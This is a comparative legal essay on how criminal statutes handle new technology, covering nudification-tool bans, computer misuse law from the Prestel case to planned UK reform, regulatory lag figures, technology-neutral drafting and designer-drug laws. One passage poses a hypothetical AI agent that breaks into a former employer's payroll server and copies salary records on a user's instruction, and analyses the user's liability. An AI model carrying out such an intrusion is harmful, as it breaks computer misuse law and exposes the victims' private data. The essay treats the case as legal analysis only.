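A website that advertises with "Undress Any Girl You Want", a slogan quoted to Minnesota legislators, is the easy case. Under section 66I, a reasonable person would understand from the advertisement what the site is for, so prosecutors would not need to examine the model. A box for users to tick to confirm consent would hardly amount to all reasonable steps, and in one study fewer than half of such apps asked about consent at all. HF 1606 would cover the site too. Tennessee's offence and section 46A might not, because a prosecutor would have to show that its makers designed it for child abuse images, not just that it accepts any photograph. The owner may also live in a country that will not extradite him.

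Suppose a man trains an add-on file on pornography and photographs of a colleague, then uploads it to a model-sharing site under her name. Section 66I fits this well, since he has adapted something and the file's name shows what it is for. But he could train the file only on ordinary pictures of her face and let users combine it with a separate model that makes nudes. Neither part would then plainly be a generator of fake intimate images. The offence also extends to things for "facilitating" their creation, which may cover the face file, but a portrait artist could have made an identical file. Measuring uplift would not distinguish his file from the artist's, because both give a model the same new ability to depict her.

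Minnesota's law might not apply to the add-on, because it exempts tools that require "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill" in shaping the output. Installing a model takes some technical knowledge but doesn't shape a picture. Adjusting the settings arguably does, so a court could decide either way. Ding and colleagues read the ban as covering apps and websites but not the models themselves. On that reading, it would stop a schoolboy using an app on his phone but not someone like Steven Anderegg, who allegedly ran Stable Diffusion on his own laptop.

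The purpose-based laws are hardest to apply to a general image service such as Grok Imagine. Tennessee's offence and section 46A would rarely apply, because its developers did not build it to make child abuse images. Under section 66I, a reasonable person would probably conclude that the company supplies it for making pictures in general. That conclusion could change if, for instance, the company promoted a "spicy" mode or kept offering the feature after learning that people mainly used it to undress women. The company would then have to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps, and no court has yet decided whether a filter that stops 99 requests in 100 is enough. HF 1606 would make the company liable for a picture that got past the filter if the picture met the law's definition, but Minnesota cannot enforce the law while the Eighth Circuit's order stands.

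## Computer misuse: one broad offence for all machines

Most laws against hacking make it a crime to get into a computer without permission, whatever the machine or the method. Unlike the bans on nudification tools, they do not have to separate abusive software from innocent software. They are a long-running test of whether one offence defined by conduct can cover tools that nobody has built yet.

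### Forgery by password

British Telecom's Prestel service let subscribers read pages of information on a television screen over the phone line. To log in, a customer typed a ten-digit number and a password, which the computer checked against its files. Between October 1984 and January 1985, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen repeatedly logged in from home as other customers. According to the House of Lords' *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), they read information they had no right to see, altered stored data and ran up charges on other people's accounts, mainly to show their skill.

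No English offence covered logging in as someone else, so prosecutors charged forgery. The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 punished anyone who made a "false instrument" to pass off as genuine. An instrument could be a disc, tape, soundtrack "or other device" on which information was stored electronically, and fooling a machine counted as fooling a person.

It was hard to say what the two men had forged. The indictment did not make this clear, and at the end of the prosecution's case the judge had to ask the prosecutor what the forged instrument was. On appeal, the prosecution argued that it was a small area of memory inside the Prestel computer, which held the number and password while they were checked and then erased them.

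A jury convicted both men in April 1986, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld that decision on 21 April 1988. Lord Brandon held that recording or storing information means keeping it for an appreciable time so that it can be retrieved later. As in *McBoyle*, the statute's list of examples hurt the prosecution, because the discs and tapes it named keep what people put on them. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Lane had also found it absurd that the forged instrument and the machine it supposedly deceived were the same piece of memory. He called the case a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into a law that didn't fit them, and said that Parliament should decide whether to make such conduct a crime.

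### The Act of 1990

Five days after the ruling, a minister told the House of Commons that the home secretary would wait for a Law Commission report before deciding on legislation, according to Hansard (1988). The All Party Internet Group's *Revision of the Computer Misuse Act* (2004), a report by members of both houses, describes what followed. In October 1989 the Commission recommended three offences. One MP's bill against hacking had already run out of time that year, but a second bill, from the backbencher Michael Colvin, received royal assent on 29 June 1990. It took effect two months later, 28 months after the ruling and almost six years after the first Prestel logins. The group thought this extremely fast for Parliament.

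Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to anyone who "causes a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data in any computer, if they know the access is unauthorised. *Computer Misuse and the Law*, a thesis, points out that they do not have to succeed. Someone who types in a stolen password is guilty even if the owner has already changed it. The offence would have covered Gold and Schifreen regardless of how long the computer kept what they typed.

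The Act does not define "computer", "program" or "data". The Law Commission had recommended leaving them undefined so that courts could apply the words to new machines. The worry in 1990 was that the Act might cover too many devices, but by 2004 organisations feared that it covered too few and asked the All Party Internet Group to add palmtops and routers. The group asked its witnesses for a case in which the lack of a definition had caused trouble, and nobody could name one. This is good evidence that leaving the terms undefined worked, since the web and the mobile phone had become common in those fourteen years.

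### The ILOVEYOU worm

The Philippines had no comparable offence on 4 May 2000, when emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" began to spread from Manila. The attachment looked like a love letter but was a program that overwrote files and mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book. It infected millions of computers around the world within days. Damage estimates reached billions of dollars, although much of that was a guess at the value of lost working time.

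Investigators soon identified Onel de Guzman, a former computing student. Prosecutors tried to charge him with theft and with violating a 1998 law on credit cards and similar "access devices", but the justice department dropped the case in August because neither charge fitted. Countries where the worm had done damage had laws against it, but extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. De Guzman admitted about twenty years later that he had written the program.

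On 14 June, less than six weeks after the outbreak, the Philippine president signed the Electronic Commerce Act, which made hacking and spreading viruses a crime. Legislators moved this quickly partly because they were already working on a bill about electronic contracts and signatures. Under the legality principle, the new offence could not apply to what de Guzman had done in May.

A new law against upskirting or deepfakes comes too late for the first victims but can protect later ones, because many offenders act separately over many years. A worm can do most of its damage in its first week. The Philippines took only six weeks to pass its law, which is a very short lag but was still too long to make a difference in this event.

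The United States already had a broad federal computer crime law when its first famous worm appeared. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the network that preceded the internet. A court sentenced him under that law to three years of probation and 400 hours of community service. The law had not stopped him from releasing the worm, but it allowed the court to hold him responsible.

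### What "authorized" means

Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 to amend a 1984 law. Its central provisions punish a person who accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) recounts that Congress was thinking of sophisticated criminals who broke into sensitive systems, and that the access offence protected mainly government and financial data.

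In 1996 Congress extended the offence to any "protected computer", a term that now includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which means almost any computer connected to the internet. Amendments in 2001 and 2008 added computers abroad and removed a requirement that the offender obtain information through an interstate or foreign communication. Congress also gave victims the right to sue.

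These expansions made an old ambiguity about what it means to exceed authorised access much more important. Computer owners decide who may use their machines and often set conditions. An employer may allow only work-related use, and a website may require real names. If breaking such a condition counts as exceeding authorised access, private companies can decide what is a federal crime. Dickinson gives the example of an employee who checks her personal email at work. Employers began using the act in ordinary disputes with former staff.

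A group of academics had the same problem when they wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the websites' terms prohibited. Fearing prosecution, they sued the government in 2016, but a federal judge did not rule until 2020 that breaking such terms was not a crime under the act.

The Supreme Court addressed the ambiguity in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. Under the act, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information that he "is not entitled so to obtain". The Court held, by six votes to three, that "so" meant through a computer the person was allowed to use. Van Buren was entitled to look up licence plates on that computer, so his reason did not matter. Botsford had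 relied on the same word in the Massachusetts upskirting case.

The majority also warned that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people for acts such as "embellishing an online-dating profile". Justice Thomas replied in dissent that permission to use someone's property normally has limits, and gave the example of a valet, who may park a car but not take it for a joyride. He also objected to using the computer habits of 2021 to decide what Congress had meant in the 1980s.

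The ruling protects the employee who checks her email, but it leaves open whether a limit on access must be technical, such as a password, or can be set by a contract. An employee who opens an unlocked folder that her contract forbids her to open may still be at risk of prosecution.

English judges had already faced the same problem. In *Bignell* (1997), police officers used the national police computer to find out about cars parked outside an ex-wife's house. The court found no offence under section 1, because the officers were authorised to use the system. Two years later, in *Allison*, the House of Lords rejected part of that reasoning. It held that permission to see some credit card records did not extend to others on the same system. Thieves had used those other records to take $1 million from cash machines.

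### For and against broad wording

Dickinson presents the CFAA as a warning against making special laws for new technology. Congress wrote it for the narrow problem of spies and hackers, but as computers spread, it came to cover ordinary office work. Its breadth also let prosecutors choose whom to charge. He prefers general law, such as trespass and fraud, which judges can adapt case by case.

*Gold and Schifreen* is a serious problem for that argument. Prosecutors relied on general law, and the courts told them that only Parliament could fill the gap. Older offences were used successfully in a few hacking cases, such as a 1985 criminal damage case, but success depended on what the intruder happened to alter. The legality principle also limits how far judges can adapt criminal laws.

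Broad wording is also practical because intruders constantly change their methods. A statute that listed guessed passwords and infected floppy disks would have needed amending when criminals turned to fake login pages. Defenders of broad wording sometimes add that prosecutors will ignore trivial breaches. This argument is weaker because it depends on trusting officials with a power the law need not have given them.

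Most of the trouble came from letting computer owners decide what counted as "authorization". Covering any machine and any method did little harm by itself, but it spread that trouble to every office. *Van Buren* narrowed the meaning of "authorization" and left the rest of the offence as broad as before. The overbreadth doctrine played little part, since breaking into a computer is rarely a form of speech.

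### Half a million emails

The original British Act had a separate offence, section 3, for unauthorised "modification" of a computer's contents. Courts had been jailing virus writers under it since 1995. But in 2002 the Crown Prosecution Service advised that section 3 might not cover all denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a machine with traffic so that nobody else can use it. Companies told the All Party Internet Group that some attacks went uninvestigated because "no crime could be framed".

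The government thought the existing wording was wide enough. The group concluded that both sides were partly right. Many attackers first take over other people's machines, which is plainly an offence, and others add data to the target. But an attacker who only fills a nearby connection with useless traffic may modify nothing. The group recommended a new offence, but it worried that this might cover protesters who all visit a website at once.

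David Lennon's case tested the old wording. He was 16 when an insurance company, Domestic & General, dismissed him in December 2003. The next month he downloaded a program called Avalanche, set it to "mail until stopped" and sent the company about half a million emails, most of which appeared to come from its human resources manager. A youth court judge dismissed the charge in November 2005. He reasoned that a mail server exists to receive emails, so the company had consented to each one.

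The appeal judges disagreed in May 2006, in the High Court of Justice's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon*. Mr Justice Jack wrote that a householder lets people use his letter box but does not consent to "having his letter box choked with rubbish". Lennon's lawyer invoked the legality principle, arguing that nobody could say which email had turned lawful messages into a crime. Jack answered that Lennon had meant to disrupt the company from the start and had set off all the emails by the single act of starting the program. Pinsent Masons' *Denial of service attacker sentenced to curfew* reports that Lennon then pleaded guilty and received a two-month curfew with an electronic tag.

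Parliament replaced section 3 that autumn anyway. According to the official notes to the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, the aim was to cover "all forms of denial of service attacks". The new offence no longer requires modification. It covers any unauthorised act in relation to a computer if the person knows the act is unauthorised and either intends to impair a computer or block access to data, or is reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence rose from five years to ten.

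| In force in England | What Parliament added | What the earlier law had missed or left in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| August 1990 | Unauthorised access; access in order to commit another crime; unauthorised modification | Misuse of other people's passwords |
| October 2008 | Any unauthorised act meant to impair a computer, or reckless about impairing it; making or supplying hacking tools | Attacks that modify nothing |
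| May 2015 | Acts that cause or risk serious damage, with up to life in prison; obtaining a hacking tool for one's own use | Penalties for the worst attacks; people who acquired tools without meaning to pass them on |

In *Cyber crime*, Fafinski (2007) used *Lennon* to illustrate the Act's "seeming inability to keep pace with technological development". The case supports the opposite view at least as well, since Lennon was convicted under the Act's original 1990 wording. But it took more than two years to establish that this wording applied, and the doubt had discouraged investigations. The new section 3 did not take effect in England until October 2008, almost two years after enactment.

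Parliament also added a ban on supplying tools, although the All Party Internet Group had advised against it because security staff use the same programs as criminals. The maker of a tool is guilty only if he intends it to be used for crime, but a supplier is also guilty if he believes that such use is likely.

### The reform now planned

The 2015 offence has produced few convictions. In July 2026 a London court sentenced Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair to five and a half years each for the 2024 attack on Transport for London, the capital's transport authority. The attack cost the authority an estimated £29 million in damage and £10 million in lost income. Theirs was only the second conviction under the offence, according to *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026).

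The existing offence was enough to convict both men, but police wanted a further power. Flowers was 17 when police arrested him, and he broke his bail conditions twice during an investigation that lasted almost two years. The government plans cybercrime risk orders, which would let courts restrict a suspect's activities before any trial and punish him if he disobeys. Existing orders of this kind do not apply to people under 18. A cybersecurity consultant told Poireault that skilled hackers would easily deceive most of the officers supervising them.

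The second part of the reform concerns people who break into systems to make them safer. Section 1 applies regardless of motive, so a researcher who tests a company's server without permission can commit the same offence as a thief. Campaigners have sought a change since January 2020, according to Computer Weekly. In December 2025 a minister promised researchers a legal defence, and the King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's programme, included a commitment to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals", as DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) reports.

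The defence may help very few of them. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites people briefed on the plans, who said that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems and that a researcher would have to stop on finding a weakness, before confirming that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation could use the defence, and about 300 people hold it in an industry of nearly 70,000. The government reportedly fears that a wider defence would give criminals legal cover. That concern is reasonable, but industry sources say that Germany, France and other countries with less restrictive laws have not reported difficulty prosecuting hackers.

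The bill is now due in 2027, according to Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*.

### An intrusion by an AI agent

Suppose a man tells an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out a series of steps by itself, to break into his former employer's payroll system and copy the salary records. The agent finds a badly protected server, writes code to get past its defences and copies the records. The man does not know how it did this.

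He is guilty under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act. He caused a computer to perform a function, whether that was his own laptop or a machine belonging to the AI company, and he intended to get access that he knew his employer had not allowed. His intent need not concern any particular computer, program or data, so it doesn't matter that he never knew which server the agent would attack. Read literally, the section applies even if the agent refuses, because his request has already made a computer do something, though a court might hesitate to go that far.

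If he told the agent to take the payroll system offline, he would be guilty under section 3, where doing an act includes "causing an act to be done". *Lennon* is a close precedent, since Avalanche also kept running after its user had started it. An AI agent makes far more choices, but the user's purpose is the same throughout. American prosecutors could combine the CFAA with a general federal provision that treats anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as having committed it, so neither country needs to amend its law for this case.

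A vaguer instruction would be harder to prosecute. If the man asked only what his former colleagues earned, and the agent broke in without being told to, prosecutors would have to prove from his messages or his earlier use of the agent that he intended an intrusion. If he did not intend one, section 1 does not apply to him.

The planned research defence would require accredited researchers to carry out tests personally. The Record found that the proposals did not address AI agents, which security companies increasingly use to look for weaknesses. A researcher who set an agent to scan a server could therefore be responsible for its acts under the offence, but lose the defence because she had not done the scanning herself.

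## How long the gaps lasted and which laws held up

The Computer Misuse Act came almost six years after the first Prestel logins and then went sixteen years without a major amendment. South Korea took less than three years to criminalise making sexual deepfakes, but had to extend the offence four years later. A law passed quickly may soon need changing, so it helps to look at speed and durability separately.

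The table lists ten gaps and one ban that came before the technology it now covers. Lag is the time from the first documented misuse to the day the law applied, except where the table gives a different end point. A dash means the event has not happened or its date is uncertain.

| Gap | First documented misuse | Enacted | In force | Early conviction | Next patch | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
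| Hacking and viruses, Philippines | May 2000 | June 2000 | — | — | — | 6 weeks to enactment |
| Upskirting, England and Wales | 2017 | February 2019 | April 2019 | — | April 2026 | About 2 years |
| Sexual deepfakes, South Korea | Late 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | — | 2024 | About 2½ years |
| Upskirting, Massachusetts | August 2010 | March 2014 | March 2014 | For filming in July 2015 | Proposed since 2021 | 3 years 7 months |
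| Upskirting, Washington | April 1999 | 2003 | May 2003 | — | — | 4 years 1 month |
| Logging in as someone else, UK | October 1984 | June 1990 | August 1990 | — | Autumn 2006 | 5 years 10 months |
| Sharing deepfakes, England and Wales | Late 2017 | October 2023 | January 2024 | — | June 2025 | About 6 years |
| Publishing deepfakes, US federal law | Late 2017 | May 2025 | May 2025 | Sentence in September 2026 | — | 7½ years |
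| Creating deepfakes, England and Wales | Late 2017 | June 2025 | February 2026 | — | — | About 8 years |
| Moving stolen aircraft between states, US | October 1926 | September 1945 | September 1945 | For a flight in December 1947 | March 2006 | Almost 19 years |
| Computer-made child abuse images, UK | After the ban | 1994 | — | — | 2009 | None |

The ten lags run from six weeks to almost nineteen years, and half are longer than five years. They are only as reliable as their starting dates. The four deepfake rows all start with the Reddit videos of late 2017, not with the first victim in each country. The English upskirting row starts with the incident that led to the campaign, although Californian prosecutors had encountered the practice in 1998. Counting from 1998, England took more than twenty years to legislate and Massachusetts more than fifteen.

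The time until a law's next amendment is only a rough measure of how well the law held up, because amendments also depend on whether anyone is paying attention. Congress added aircraft to the vehicle theft law six decades before it added boats. The delay probably reflects a lack of interest in boats more than the quality of the wording.

### Why some legislatures moved faster

A court ruling can speed up legislation because it ends the argument over whether a gap exists. Massachusetts acted two days after its highest court ruled, and Washington acted in less than eight months. But Parliament took 26 months to pass a hacking law after *Gold and Schifreen*, and Congress took more than fourteen years to act after *McBoyle*. The difference seems to depend on how much harm the ruling left unpunished. Stealing an aeroplane was still a crime in Illinois, so the Supreme Court had ruled out only federal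 prosecution. In Massachusetts, anyone who wore a skirt on a trolley could imagine being the next victim, and prosecutors had no good alternative charge.

The legislatures that acted fastest also had written proposals to work from. Philippine legislators were already working on a bill about electronic contracts, and two upskirting bills were in committee in Boston. In Britain, the Law Commission had published its recommendations on hacking eight months before the Computer Misuse Act received royal assent. But a proposal alone does not prompt a legislature to act. The Boston bills had been pending for more than thirteen months, and the Law Commission's 2022 proposal on taking intimate images was not enacted for almost four years.

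Having another state's law to copy helps in the same limited way. Massachusetts borrowed phrases for its 2014 amendment, but only after a prosecution under its existing law had failed.

The First Amendment had a clearer effect on how long American laws survived than on how quickly they passed. Free-speech objections helped defeat bills in Congress from 2016 onwards, but Virginia passed a deepfake offence in 2019, four years before Parliament did, even though no British court can strike down an Act. Parliament's delays came from a long official review, an election and ministers who held back commencement. The Supreme Court struck down the central clause of Congress's 1996 ban on computer-generated images after six years, and Texas lost its ban on sexually motivated photography altogether.

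### The lag for AI rules

An analysis posted online in 2026 tried to measure the same kind of delay for AI regulation. Its author chose six AI milestones, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, self-driving cars and the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, and looked for official responses in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each milestone and jurisdiction, the author recorded when the capability became public, when an official body first recognised it and when the first binding rule took effect.

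In many of these pairings, no binding rule had taken effect when the observation period ended on 31 December 2025. The author treated them as right-censored, meaning that their outcome lies beyond the period of observation. For example, if a country had no binding rule covering ChatGPT by that date, its exact lag is unknown but must be more than 37 months. Dropping such cases would make governments look faster than they are, because slow responses are most likely to be unfinished. If more than half of a country's cases are unfinished, the country may have no median lag.

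The median lag was 10.2 months for China and between 32.1 and 62.2 months for the EU. No median could be calculated for the United States or the United Kingdom. Governments often recognised a new capability soon after its release, so the delay usually came from writing binding law.

The Chinese figure is unstable, since a second calculation that merged the milestones gave a median of 31 months, three times as long. One reason may be double counting. China's lags of 8.5 months for ChatGPT and 5.0 months for GPT-4 both end with the same generative AI rules, which took effect in August 2023. If one law counts as the response to several milestones, the latest milestone gets the shortest lag, even if the legislature has not become faster. The author gives a similar warning about the EU's AI Act.

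A law proposed early may still not cover the capability that later arrives. The EU proposed its AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out, so the analysis gives it a negative recognition lag for that milestone. But the proposal had no provisions for general-purpose models, and legislators had to draft a new chapter for them during negotiations.

These figures also differ from the table above because they count regulation of any kind, most of it addressed to companies, and start when a capability is announced, not when somebody misuses it. The two methods can measure very different periods. The United States began regulating aviation in 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight. The theft in *McBoyle* took place that October, but the federal vehicle theft law did not cover aircraft for almost 19 more years.

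A measure based on new rules also misses enforcement under existing ones. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT about 120 days after its release, using powers it already had under the EU's general data protection law.

### Neutral wording and its limits

Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether laws should name technologies. The Dutch scholar Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, argued that a law should avoid naming specific technologies so that it lasts, but only as far as people can still tell what it requires. In his view, the right balance between durability and clarity depends on the law's purpose, how quickly the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation. He suggested combining abstract rules with concrete ones and reviewing the concrete ones periodically.

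Certainty matters more in criminal law than elsewhere because of the legality principle. Some of the laws that lasted combine the two levels as Koops recommends, as California's peeping offence does with its open-ended list of instruments. Periodic review is much rarer, and Massachusetts still has its sentencing anomaly.

Bennett Moses (2007) is more sceptical in *Recurring Dilemmas*, arguing that supporters of neutral drafting expect it both to treat existing technologies equally and to protect against ones not yet invented. Good drafting can often achieve equal treatment, but it cannot reliably make a law future-proof.

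Her example is car brakes. A law requiring anti-lock brakes favours one product, while a law setting a maximum stopping distance treats every existing kind of brake alike. But if someone invented a car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit, it would break the stopping-distance rule despite being safe. The legislature could keep moving to broader aims until it reached a rule such as "All must act so as to preserve human life", which would cover every future vehicle but give manufacturers no guidance. She advises drafting a law at the most general level at which it still works in practice.

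Criminal laws have to be more specific than most laws, because people must be able to tell what could send them to prison. Citron's proposal to punish every invasion of sexual privacy is nearly as general as such a law could be. The Law Commission's proposed offence of taking or sharing an intimate image is more specific, and Parliament was willing to enact most of it.

The cases support Bennett Moses's doubts, but they also suggest that the whole debate focuses too much on technology. The table below roughly sorts fifteen of the gaps from earlier sections, although a few could go in more than one row.

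| What the wording got wrong | Laws that left a gap |
|---|---|
| The object or technique | US vehicle theft (1919); British forgery (1981); California's civil privacy law; Britain's manual offence (2015) |
| The place | California peeping (before the 1998 incidents were addressed); Washington voyeurism (1998) |
| The victim's state or activity | English voyeurism (2003); Massachusetts voyeurism (2004) |
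| The motive | English image sharing (2015); Virginia deepfakes (2019) |
| The forbidden act | British computer modification (1990); South Korean deepfakes (2020); English image sharing (2023) |
| How the offender got the picture, or on what understanding | California image sharing (2013 and 2014) |

Only four of the fifteen statutes failed mainly because of how they described an object or technique. The other eleven were largely neutral about devices but still left gaps because their drafters had a particular place or offender in mind, such as a changing room, a vengeful former boyfriend or a hacker who alters files. Removing device names from a statute does not correct those assumptions.

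Some assumptions are almost impossible to notice in advance. Bennett Moses points out that a legislator in 1800 had no reason to think the word "mother" was ambiguous, because one woman could not yet carry another's genetic child. California's drafters in 2014 had just as little reason to ask whose body appears in a deepfake.

Since drafting alone cannot solve the problem, Bennett Moses also looks to agencies, judges and law reform bodies. Agencies can update detailed rules faster than a legislature can, judges can interpret a statute in light of its purpose, and law reform bodies can watch for new problems. Judges have less room to interpret by purpose in criminal law than in other fields. Holmes, for example, refused to extend the vehicle theft law to aircraft merely because the same policy seemed to apply. An agency can update a list of banned devices, but people must still be able to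 find out what is on it. Criminal law therefore has to rely more on law reform bodies, which can recommend changes but cannot enact them.

### The case for naming the technology

Technology-neutral laws do not always last longer. In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, Greenberg points to American copyright law, which has relied on neutral default rules for four decades. Congress has still had to revise the law many times, and the law has treated equivalent technologies inconsistently. He proposes writing laws for known technologies, with neutral wording within each domain, and letting courts and agencies decide whether those laws cover later inventions.

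The first half of this proposal describes two of the most durable offences rather well, since both specify a domain and leave everything inside it open. The Computer Misuse Act covers breaking into computers by any method. The British ban on pseudo-photographs covers images that look like photographs, however they are made.

The second half of Greenberg's advice works less well for crimes. A court that extends an offence to a new kind of act may send someone to prison for something that no law clearly covered, whereas extending copyright to a new kind of file may mean that one company owes another money. A legislature that follows the advice in a criminal code should expect to do more of the updating itself rather than leave it to the courts.

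In 2010 the American law professor Paul Ohm argued that tying a surveillance law to a particular technology could be useful, because the law would stop fitting once the technology changed and legislators would have to reconsider the matter. A technology-neutral law might instead let the police use a powerful new method that nobody had debated.

This depends on legislators returning to the subject. The main American statute on police access to electronic communications dates from 1986, and Congress has not thoroughly revised it since. Its drafters meant it to accommodate changes in technology, but parts of it are now decades out of date, according to Brookings' *It’s time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026). Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, wants Congress to replace the statute's inconsistencies with technology-neutral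 rules.

The consequences of an outdated law also depend on whom it restrains. Ohm was concerned with limits on the police and with powers that might grow unnoticed. When a voyeurism offence becomes outdated, victims are left unprotected until the legislature acts. His argument therefore suits new police powers, or offences that restrict speech, better than offences that protect people from one another.

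### The case for waiting

Dickinson thinks legislatures should usually leave new technology alone. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. When passenger lifts were new, judges applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules, including a Minnesota law that required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

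Most of his evidence comes from civil law. He argues that courts can apply defamation law to chatbots without a new statute, because someone who publishes a false and damaging statement can be liable whether a person or a machine composed it. Civil judges regularly apply existing rules to new technology. In an example from Bennett Moses, a 1955 English court had to decide whether its rule for the telephone or its rule for the post governed a contract accepted by telex, an early system for sending typed messages. It chose the telephone rule.

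A criminal court cannot reason as freely as a civil court, and the victims of upskirting and deepfakes needed more than damages. Dickinson's section headed "Dark Patterns, Deep Fakes, and Consumer Protection" discusses manipulative website designs but not fake pictures of people. Defamation would be a poor substitute for a criminal offence in deepfake cases, because a man who shares a fake nude and labels it as fake has arguably made no false statement about the woman in it.

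His warning about haste has some support. Massachusetts wrote its amendment in two days, and the same act produced the sentencing anomaly. But slow drafting did not reliably produce better laws. Congress took more than fourteen years to respond to *McBoyle* and still left out boats. Parliament spent years on intimate images, with expert advice, and passed a sharing offence that did not cover making a fake. The hurried Massachusetts amendment survived its first serious test in court.

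In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) call statutes "sticky" because people adapt to them and inertia keeps even bad ones in place. They recommend three devices for legislators who must act: a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it; a sunrise clause, which delays its start until conditions such as trained staff are in place; and a compulsory review of its effects.

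England has tried something close to a sunrise clause, in that Parliament often lets ministers choose when an offence starts, but it does not say what must happen first. As a result, the offence of creating deepfakes did not take effect for more than seven months, until a scandal broke. If the Act had set conditions or a deadline for starting the offence, ministers would have found it harder to delay without giving a reason.

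Sunset clauses are riskier for criminal offences than for reporting duties. If a reporting duty lapses by accident, companies send in fewer forms, but when an offence lapses, people can do the harm lawfully until the legislature acts, and the legality principle prevents anyone from punishing them later. A sunset makes more sense for a law, such as a software ban, that restricts a tool with many innocent uses, especially if an older offence still covers the harm.

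### Designer drugs

Drug law is a test case from outside these fields. When a government bans a drug by name, chemists can change the molecule slightly and sell a version the ban doesn't cover. Legislators have tried to prevent this by banning whole classes of substances, including ones nobody has made yet.

The US Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act in 1986. As most courts read it, the Act treats a substance as a banned drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest federal lists, if it has or is claimed to have a similar effect, and if the seller intends people to consume it. Sellers responded by printing "not for human consumption" on the packets.

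Similarity has no agreed scientific measure, so expert witnesses can disagree about the same molecule. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court also held that prosecutors must prove the seller knew the substance was controlled or knew the features that made it an analogue. In 2012 Congress supplemented the general ban by going back to naming drugs, and listed 26 synthetic ones.

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 applies to substances based on their effects, not their similarity to banned drugs. It bans the supply of any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Since this would include coffee and wine, the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, medicines and ordinary food. Possessing a substance for one's own use is not an offence under the Act, except in prison or other custody.

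The Act required the government to review its operation, much as Dickinson and Frazier recommend. In its November 2018 review, the Home Office reported that open sales had largely ended, with more than 300 shops closing or no longer selling new psychoactive substances. In the national crime survey for England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 24 who had used one of these substances in the past year fell from 2.6% before the ban to 1.2% the year after.

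But street dealers took over much of the supply, and synthetic cannabis remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. Deaths involving new psychoactive substances in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. The review could not easily isolate the Act's effect because ministers had also brought many synthetic cannabis products under the older, stricter drug law in December 2016.

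Patching continued under the broad definition. In 2017, two trials over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed after arguments that the gas was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument the same year. In November 2023 the government moved the gas to the older drug law, which made possessing it for recreational use a crime.

The American ban on variants of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, depended on renewal for more than seven years. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class, defining them by particular changes to the fentanyl molecule. This definition is more precise than "substantially similar", and prosecutors do not have to prove that a given variant has any effect. Congress extended the ban repeatedly until the HALT Fentanyl Act made it permanent in July 2025. The repeated deadlines let legislators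 reconsider the ban, but they also left police and defendants uncertain whether it would continue.

Law enforcement encounters with these variants fell by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19, according to the US Government Accountability Office. China's ban on the whole class, which took effect in May 2019, may explain part of the fall. American overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone, mainly fentanyl itself, rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to more than 70,000 in 2021. Ordinary fentanyl was already illegal to sell without authorisation, so closing the gap for its variants could not have prevented most of those deaths.

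Suppliers also moved outside the class. Nitazenes, opioids with a different chemical structure, began appearing in American drug seizures around 2019, and Britain banned them as a group in January 2025. Defining a class by structure encourages this kind of substitution. Britain's definition by effect leaves no obvious substitute molecule, but it depends on a long list of exemptions, and sellers can still move to another part of the market.

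### Gaps that never became news

Nearly every case in the comparative table is there because something went wrong in public, so the table makes the law look less prepared for new technology than it usually is. Bennett Moses (2003) observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that most inventions don't require the law to change. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a new device, and the latest model of car is subject to the same traffic rules as the previous one.

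Older offences covered several of the misuses in earlier sections too. The United States already had a computer crime law when Robert Morris released his worm. A Californian who flew a drone up to a bedroom window in 2015 could have been guilty under an offence that did not yet mention drones. Cases like these rarely lead to a campaign or a new act, so anyone who looks for amendments will miss them. Amendments are also an unreliable sign that a gap existed, since some, like California's 2019 drone clause, closed no gap.

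The effect on the measured lags is harder to predict. Legislatures probably close some gaps early, in routine bills that attract no attention, and including those would shorten the average. Other gaps are still open, so they have no closing date. England, for example, has no offence of filming clothed strangers in the street, and if that counts as a gap, it has lasted for more than a century. The AI analysis could include unfinished cases only because its author had chosen the milestones before looking for laws.

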